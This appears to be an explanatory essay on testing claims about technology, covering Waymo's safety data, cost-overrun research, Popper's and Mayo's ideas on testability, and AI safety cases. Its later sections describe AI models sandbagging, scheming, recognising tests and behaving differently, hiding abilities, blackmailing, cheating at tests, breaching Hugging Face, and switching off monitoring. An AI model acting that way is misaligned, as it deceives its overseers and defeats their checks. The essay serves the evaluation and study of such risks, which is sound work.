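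Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, beginning when the company had driven far fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that, over 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Anyone can download the company's data and repeat the calculation.

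The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

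The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving cars from another company, Zoox, but without mileage they could not tell whether either company's crash rate was good or bad. A company with a high crash rate has little reason to publish the mileage that would reveal it.

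Waymo's record has gaps too. It covers surface streets in cities with almost no snow, and it combines many versions of the software. To match human drivers, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but it says it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths alone. These gaps don't cast doubt on the finding on injuries, and Waymo is safer than the average driver on the streets where it operates.

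Most of this evidence came from use after release, the kind AI developers say they are waiting for. It exists because crashes are hard to miss, the law required companies to report them, and decades of data on human drivers were available for comparison. Waymo had to make a case that its cars were safe enough before it had these results, and it now uses the road data to check that judgement.

### Were the cost estimates mistakes or lies?

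Musk's forecasts come from one man, and some may have been sincere. Hundreds of forecasts and their results would help show whether promoters in general are too hopeful or dishonest. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects from 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and completed between 1927 and 1998. It compares each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusted for inflation.

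| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Costs came in above the estimate in 86% of projects. The researchers also found no sign that estimates had improved in 70 years.

Planners may underestimate a project's cost out of optimism, or deliberately, to get it approved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying is the best explanation, since low estimates win approval and hardly anyone is punished for them. They argue that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost, and that honest optimists would have learned from their profession's mistakes over seven decades. They also cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners admitted to having "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

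In 1987 the owner of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. A 10% allowance would have been enough only if almost everything had gone to plan, which practically never happens on a project of that size.

The statistics are much stronger evidence of bias than of motive. Wachs interviewed people about only a small number of projects, and the three authors say they have not finally proved that lying is the main cause. They also did not test an innocent explanation. Suppose three cities each plan a railway that will cost $1 billion, and their honest estimates are $0.8 billion, $1 billion and $1.2 billion. If the government funds the one with the lowest estimate, it gets an overrun of 25%, although the estimates were right on average. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this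 argument in a 2013 paper on whether overruns come from "deception or selection".

Other critics questioned the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, objected that the 2002 paper's sample did not represent transport projects in general and that its baseline exaggerated overruns. They preferred to measure from the budget at the time of the contract, when planners know more about the design. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that people use the earlier estimate to decide whether to build. They added that the 2002 paper had admitted its sample was unrepresentative and had argued that this made overruns look smaller, because managers of the worst projects tend not to share their figures.

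Flyvbjerg's side is right about the baseline. Someone who approves a railway expecting it to cost $1 billion has been misled if it costs $1.45 billion, whatever the contract said later. The sampling problem is harder to dismiss. A very low p-value shows that the overruns in the sample are not due to chance, but it can't show that the missing projects were similar. Outsiders can't easily check, because many owners supplied their data on condition that it stayed confidential.

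Researchers still disagree about what causes overruns. By 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues attributed them to behavioural bias, including both optimism and deliberate understatement. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for optimism, the "planning fallacy", did not stand up to close scrutiny.

### Correcting a forecast without knowing the motive

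Reference-class forecasting makes much of this dispute unnecessary. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who advised forecasters to start from how similar cases turned out before looking at the details of their own. For a railway it takes three steps:

1. Collect finished railways for which both the estimate and the final cost are known.
2. Work out how far the costs overran, including how widely the overruns varied.
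3. Decide how large a risk of overspending is acceptable, and raise the new estimate to match.

Based on the 2002 figures, a railway that its planners expect to cost $1 billion needs a budget of $1.45 billion to cover the average overrun. If overruns followed a bell curve, a government that wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would need to add about 77% (45% + 0.84 × 38%), for a total of $1.77 billion. The real distribution has a longer upper tail, so some projects will still far exceed that budget.

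The correction works whether the planners were hopeful or dishonest, because it uses only the results of past projects. But a promoter who knows that officials will add 45% can defeat it by cutting the original estimate by 31%, which leaves the total the same as before. Somebody also has to choose which class of projects to use. The Channel Tunnel could count as a railway, with an average overrun of 45%, or as a tunnel, with an average of 34%. Both figures would have been too low, though much better guides than 10%.

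### Promised technologies and climate targets

Just as underestimating a project's cost makes it look cheap, promising a future technology can make it seem less risky to delay climate action. McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* traces five phases of international climate policy, each with its own kind of target and its own hopes for technology.

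| Phase | How people framed the target | Promised technologies | Result by 2020, in their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests | Britain's nuclear revival produced one more plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, early carbon capture | Fuel switching and some efficiency gains; capture got little further than research |
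| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants | Negligible use |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget of emissions | Burning plants for energy and storing the carbon | Negligible use |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | More ways of removing carbon from the air | Unproven |

Much of the error in forecasts for climate technology came from economic models. Researchers use these models to find the cheapest way to meet a target, and the models discount costs far in the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years' time for $200 counts as only about $17 today. A model's plan will therefore include that removal instead of a cut that costs $50 now, even if nobody has yet built a machine to do it. If nobody ever does, the carbon dioxide will still be in the air and the chance to make the $50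 cut will have passed.

McLaren and Markusson think people can make each promise sincerely and see only later that it helped to postpone action, so they don't accuse the modellers of bad faith. A promise's role also changes over time. Carbon removal began as a way to meet targets more cheaply, but after years of delay the models could hardly meet them without it.

Their evidence is a historical account, with most of its national examples from Britain. It shows clearly how the technologies entered the models, but is weaker on whether governments would have done more without those technologies, since higher fuel bills would have been unpopular in any case. The most concrete example is "CCS-readiness", the promise that a power station could add carbon capture later, which they say made it easier to keep building fossil-fuel plants.

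Some climate forecasts were too pessimistic. For years the International Energy Agency, whose outlooks many governments use, published scenarios in which the number of new solar panels soon levelled off, but installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios show where existing policies lead and are not predictions. Still, a forecast that is too pessimistic can also delay action, because a government that expects solar power to stay expensive has a reason to approve another gas plant.

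One likely reason for the difference is that factories make solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them and cut the price. A carbon capture plant, however, is a large construction project, with the problems Flyvbjerg found in such projects.

### What a promise does before anyone can check it

Sociologists have studied why such promises are so influential before anyone knows whether they are true. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, described in the 1990s how a promise turns into an obligation. Scientists say that a technology is possible. A funder then pays for a programme to develop it, with targets that the scientists now have to meet. Competitors join because they risk falling behind if the promise turns out to be true. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente brought this work together in 2006 under the name "the sociology of expectations".

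A promise can even come true because people act on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers came to treat this as a schedule because each assumed that its rivals would keep to it, and for decades they mostly did. Musk's promise of robotaxis also attracted investors, but their money could not make rare situations on the road occur more often.

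So the theory explains why people make bold promises and why others act on them, but not which promises will fail. Borup and colleagues do warn that the people closest to a technology often know most about its uncertainties, while those further away hear a more confident story. An investor who wants to know when a safety method will be ready would do well to ask the researchers working on it, preferably in private.

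### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who compare AI with earlier technologies tend to choose famous failures, which makes failure look more common than it was. Suppose 20 out of 100 technology forecasts turn out badly wrong, and the public remembers 90% of those but only 10% of the other 80. It then remembers 18 failures and 8 successes, so the failure rate looks like 69% instead of 20%.

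The list of driverless-car forecasts overrepresents failures, because people quote Musk's forecasts for being so wrong. McLaren and Markusson selected technologies that fit a pattern, and solar power does not fit it. Flyvbjerg's sample is the least affected by this kind of selection, because he and his co-authors included every project with usable data, but projects such as railways are very different from AI models.

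The delay in driverless cars therefore doesn't show that powerful AI will also arrive late. Forecasts of AI abilities have been both too high and too low, and cautious experts have often underestimated them. AI looks more like solar panels than carbon capture in one respect, because developers train new models every few months, sell them to millions of people and learn from each model.

The lesson about demonstrations applies much better to AI. A model that completes an impressive task in a demonstration may still do something destructive in rare cases, so evidence of its safety is likely to come later than evidence of its ability.

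AI developers could also publish more of the kind of data that made it possible to check Waymo's record. For a programming agent, that would mean the number of tasks it did, how many times it deleted something it shouldn't have, and how often human programmers do the same. Such a comparison would be impossible for an AI-assisted epidemic because there is no ordinary human rate to compare against.

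The harm caused by delay also differs. When Tesla's robotaxis failed to appear in 2020, people kept driving their own cars, and the delay mainly hurt those who had believed the date. Carbon capture is a closer parallel for a developer that relies on future safety research, because power stations kept emitting carbon while the technology was delayed, just as a developer's models stay in use if its safety methods are late.

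## How can a claim about safety, benefits or dates be tested?

Elon Musk forecast driverless robotaxis in 2020, and by the end of that year anyone could see that the forecast had failed. Few claims about AI are as easy to check. If a company calls a model safe enough without saying what would make it unsafe, no later event can prove the company wrong.

### What a claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. In *Science as Falsification* (1963), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case at once and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper answered that Adler's experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. Adler could count any case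 as confirmation because his theory didn't rule any out.

Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during the eclipse of 1919. If they had not, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when people who did not hold the theory would have expected a different result. He also wanted both sides to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

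People can explain away even a failed prediction. Scientists who derive a prediction from a theory also assume that their instruments work and that they have left nothing out, so if the prediction fails, they can blame one of those assumptions instead of the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis.

An excuse for a failed prediction can be a good one if it makes a new prediction that can be tested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how Uranus, in the 19th century, strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism but predicted nothing new.

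A developer's explanation for a missed deadline can be tested if it includes a specific prediction. Suppose a developer says that a safety method is late because the team lacked computing power. Outsiders can check this explanation if the developer adds that the method will be ready three months after the team gets 1,000 more chips, but not if it says only that research is unpredictable.

### Severe tests

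A claim can be falsifiable and still face only tests that it was bound to pass. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo writes that we have no evidence for a claim if our method was practically guaranteed to agree with it, whether or not it was true. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". Her *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) defines the severity of a test as the probability that it would have found evidence against the claim if the claim were false.

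Her main example is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for treatment that a statistical model would choose for them. The model's designers were supposed to check its predictions on samples they had held back, but a whistleblower said they had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the data used to build the model separate from the data used to test it, the model did no better than chance. One of the designers, Anil Potti, dismissed their result because they hadn't used his method.

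Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose a model completes 300 tasks without a destructive action. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Completing 300 tasks without a failure is therefore a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, in line with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. It hardly tests the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a model with exactly that rate would have only a 3% chance of failing at least once in 300 tasks.

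Mayo also distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested for it properly. A developer may likewise have good reason to think a small upgrade is harmless, but shouldn't present that judgement from experience as a test result.

### Six things to fix in advance

Before anyone sees the result, a testable claim needs six things:

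1. The quantity that someone will measure.
2. The threshold it must stay below or reach.
3. The date by which this must happen.
4. The judge who decides.
5. The result that would refute the claim, including how to treat an unclear one.
6. What the company will do if the claim fails.

Well-known claims about AI usually lack at least one of these. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code had a threshold and a date, but he didn't say whose code he meant. OpenAI set a date for its automated research intern and then judged for itself that the intern had arrived. xAI set a 50% limit on its dishonesty test and released a model that scored 71.9%.

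The British government has recommended defining thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites this advice and collects complaints that company frameworks fall short of it. One complaint concerns the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI's framework used for help with weapons of mass destruction. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether the help was meaningful, even with the same test results.

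Readers also need to know who evaluated the system. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model.

The table rewrites two real statements. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making weapons of mass destruction. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that AI might help to end disease within a decade or so. All the figures in the new versions are invented.

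| | Safety claim | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of novices who complete a harmless version of the hardest laboratory steps, with the model and without it | US cancer deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
| Threshold | The model raises the share by less than 10 percentage points | At least 50% below the 2025 rate |
| Date | Before release | The figures for 2035 |
| Judge | A named outside laboratory | The national statistics agency |
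| Refuting result | The 95% confidence interval reaches 10 points or more | Any smaller fall |
| Action | The company adds safeguards and has them tested before release | The company stops citing the forecast as a reason to release models early |

DeepMind's original claim would still hold for a model that got novices through most of the stages most of the time, because that is not "consistently or completely". The new version is also harder to pass by chance. If the model really raised success by 10 points, the trial would wrongly clear it only about 2.5% of the time.

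But the trial has to be large enough. If 20% of novices succeed without help and each group has 50 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the model would fail even if both groups succeeded equally often. With 400 people in each group, the margin is under 6 points, and a model that gave no help would pass about 94% of the time.

Hassabis said that AI "might" help to end disease, so his forecast wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. That is fine in an interview, and he wasn't defending a release. But a company using such a forecast to defend one would need something closer to what the table sets out. The threshold also has to be risky in Popper's sense. If cancer deaths were going to fall by 15% anyway, a forecast of a 10% fall would come true without AI. Even a 50% fall wouldn't prove that AI had caused it, so the company would also have to measure how much of the fall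 came from treatments that AI helped to develop.

### Scoring forecasts and missed deadlines

A single failure doesn't refute a forecast that gives a probability, because something with a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten. We can still score the forecaster with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better.

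- A 90% forecast that comes true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- A 90% forecast that fails scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten has an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If those forecasts come true only half the time, the average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. If ten independent forecasts each have a 90% chance of coming true, four or more will fail only about 1.3% of the time. Four failures in ten would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence, although a single failure would not.

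A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability. Sam Altman called an automated research intern by September 2026 "plausible", a word that could cover both a 30% chance and a 90% chance. If the intern arrived on time, those two forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.01, where lower is better.

Companies rarely attach probabilities to their deadlines, but a missed one still tells us something about them. Suppose that a reliable company meets 80% of its deadlines and an unreliable one meets 20%, and that at first we think a company is equally likely to be either. A reliable company misses a deadline 20% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time. After one miss, the probability that the company is reliable is

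0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

Each further miss divides the odds by four. Two misses bring them to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. The table shows the effect of starting with more trust.

| Initial probability that the company is reliable | After one miss | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 95% | 83% | 54% | 23% |

The calculation assumes that the misses are independent once we know which kind of company it is, but often they aren't. If one late computer delivery delays three projects, the second and third misses add little evidence to the first. Musk's missed robotaxi dates for 2020 and 2021 probably had the same cause, a technical problem harder than he expected, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated misses would be.

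Meeting a deadline is useful evidence that a company is reliable only if the deadline is hard enough that an unreliable company would often miss it. If even an unreliable company would meet 75% of its easy goals, meeting one raises a 50% estimate that the company is reliable to only about 52%. Anthropic's first two roadmap goals were probably this easy, unlike its later goal on finding jailbreaks.

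### When the results don't support the conclusion

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests asking what exactly a company claims, what it actually tested, and whether the two match. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, compared claims and tests in company reports on models from the first half of 2025. He concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

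OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. On one, o3 did so well that the test was nearly useless for telling strong models apart. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

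Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies were underestimating their models. On one set of cyber tests, Meta's model scored 5%, and other researchers raised that to 100% by running the tests better. Meta turned out to be right that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but its test was not severe, because a much more capable model could also have failed it.

A test result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing under that rule (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only a 10% chance with a single try. DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

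Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor testing because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. His main complaint, that companies don't say what result would change their minds, doesn't depend on those examples. A company can write this down with almost no effort, and it knows the answer if it has thought about its threshold at all.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

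A published safety case gives outsiders more to examine than a table of scores. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. DeepMind claimed that a model could do so only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

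In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in DeepMind's argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each first read the case alone, so that they wouldn't all fix on the same problems. They then checked its scope and logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing against DeepMind's conclusion.

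Some of the gaps the reviewers found were in the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't say what would make the case invalid. This omission was important because the case relied partly on the model lacking situational awareness, an ability that also makes a product more useful and that DeepMind was therefore working to create.

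The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. Nobody was hiding anything when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024 that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code.

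CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could respond that Google releases important updates in stages and would catch a bad one early. That would be a fair defense, like the astronomers' unseen planet, because someone could test it by planting harmless faults and counting how many got through.

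The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the conclusion DeepMind wanted, that Gemini lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

The reviewers recommend that a developer:

- say which decision the safety case is meant to support;
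- define the harm, the system and the setting;
- explain how long the case remains valid, and why;
- supply its own analysis of how harm could happen;
- name the parts of the argument it considers weakest;
- say when it is withholding evidence, and show that evidence to trusted reviewers if possible.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard needed for a release decision, although they weren't sure that the company had used it for one. Some of their criticisms are that the case doesn't follow a particular format, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop the method they applied. But most of their questions would occur to a careful reader with no interest in the format. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the case, since nobody outside the company could have found these problems otherwise.

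One round of review took four person-months, but the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. A company that wants this kind of review before a release has to give reviewers its argument while it is still building the model, then add the final test results.

### How small doubts add up

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of an argument. One example is that the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Developers can remove a defeater by gathering evidence against it or changing the system. Any defeaters that remain lower the confidence that the whole argument deserves.

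Confidence in a safety argument falls quickly as the number of claims that must all be true grows. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small piece of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needed 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, the total falls to 48%. A full safety case has many more components, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such high confidence about uncertain future events.

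This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs every one of them. A developer can be more confident when separate arguments each support the same conclusion. DeepMind's case had this form, because it was enough for Gemini to lack either stealth or awareness. If we were 80% sure that it lacked each ability, and the two judgments were independent, we could be 96% sure that it lacked at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But sandbagging could undermine both sets of tests. If there were a 10% chance that the model was hiding both abilities, our confidence couldn't exceed 90%, however many tests of the same kind it failed.

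The percentages are guesses. The paper tries using language models as a panel of experts so that the estimates depend less on one person's opinion. This makes them easier to reproduce, but the models could repeat the same mistake each time. The paper's advice on which doubts to investigate first seems more useful. It recommends that developers consider how likely each doubt is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to settle. It also recommends that outsiders look for doubts, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

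Without that kind of challenge, a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

### Rare disasters, watchful models and gamed metrics

No company can run a severe test of the claim that its model will never cause a catastrophe. But it can test the smaller claims that this one depends on, such as whether filters block a certain share of attacks or whether staff notice a planted fault. Pistillo suggests looking for "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. A model that lacks one of these skills can't cause a catastrophe in that way, and developers get a warning when the skill appears.

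Testing for a precursor skill can support a safety claim only if severe harm requires that skill. DeepMind treated expert stealth as necessary for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike update caused severe harm without it. A company that relies on precursors should therefore invite other people to look for ways that severe harm could happen without them.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time if the model behaved normally, but the model had a 40% chance of recognising the test and behaving well. The test would then catch it only 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.95), and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

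Developers can partly measure how well testers detect hidden abilities by training some models to hide an ability, then asking testers to find it without telling them which models were trained this way. If the testers find it in 27 of 30 such models, their method has passed a fairly demanding test. The 90% success rate is much better than having no figure, but it is probably optimistic, because a model that learned to hide abilities by itself might do so better than the 30 that were trained to.

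Fixed metrics are also easy to game. A company that trains its model on the questions that will decide the release is almost certain to get a good score, but that score proves very little. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance for the related reason that fixed tests may miss new risks.

A company can avoid most of this by fixing the six elements but letting the judge keep the questions secret and write new ones for each model. If the company finds a test is faulty, it can replace the test, provided it announces the change before seeing the new results and reports the model's score on both versions. It mustn't choose the test after seeing the scores, as happened with the samples at Duke.

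### Are predictions of doom testable?

People who warn that AI will kill everyone also make claims about safety, and critics say these claims cannot be tested. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with alien goals, and that these AIs will wipe out humanity once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory with no testable predictions about weaker systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". All three have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

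Barnett and his co-authors make two main criticisms of Yudkowsky and Soares. The first is that the pair explain new evidence only after it arrives. According to the essay, they didn't predict that language models would be so easy to make friendly, but have always said that their theory was compatible with it. The second is that the evidence the pair cite doesn't fit their theory. They list cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating at programming and flattering users as signs of alien drives, but people do all of these things too. Barnett and his co-authors think developers will go on making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

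In an online discussion of the essay, one reader answered that some dangers can't appear until AI is very capable. He added that when researchers produce bad behaviour in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial, though the experiment was only meant to show that such behaviour was possible. Another reader pointed out that an AI's goals don't need to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals could be a disaster too.

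Yudkowsky answers this kind of criticism with a parable in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, tells people to ignore theory and look at the record, in which everyone who invested has received 144% of their money back after two years. In Mayo's terms, those payments don't test whether the scheme is honest, because a fraud would have made them too.

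As the Ponzi scheme parable illustrates, years of polite conversation wouldn't reveal a dangerous AI if it behaved well while it was weak. But whether a dangerous AI would behave that way is disputed. Investigators know from past cases how Ponzi schemes end, whereas nobody has seen an AI wait for years and then turn on people. The parable therefore counters one objection to the theory without providing evidence for it.

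Events since the essay came out haven't settled the matter. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were also cheating on a test, which is consistent with both sides' views. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as an AI pursuing a goal that nobody wanted, at other people's expense. Barnett and his co-authors could reply that they had named this kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks, and that OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards.

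A better test would need conflicting predictions. Suppose researchers gave each new generation of models a similar opportunity to switch off their monitoring, in settings the models couldn't distinguish from real work, and 4% of the models took it at first. Barnett's side could predict that developers would at least halve the rate with each generation, to 0.5% or less after three. Yudkowsky's side could predict that the rate would fall in familiar settings but stay above 2% in new ones. An outside group would choose the new settings and publish the results. Neither side has made these predictions, and both would probably want to change the numbers.

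Such a test couldn't settle the whole argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the decisive moment comes when AI is strong enough to win, and that safety methods that worked before then may fail afterwards. Good results from three generations of AI would count against their view that developers don't get what they train for, but not against a sudden change later. One reader of the essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon. Bets are a good way to get people to agree on a date and a judge, but nobody could collect on a bet about extinction.

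Evidence of danger needs severe tests as well. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor" and rely on cherry-picked results. Almost any model might misbehave after enough attempts, so researchers who adjust a scenario until a model does something alarming have shown that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

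An untestable prediction can still be true. Popper thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and that an untestable idea could be important and become testable later, but that evidence couldn't support it until then. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt anyone who is almost certain of doom. It gives a developer no reason to think its own model is safe, because that claim also needs evidence.
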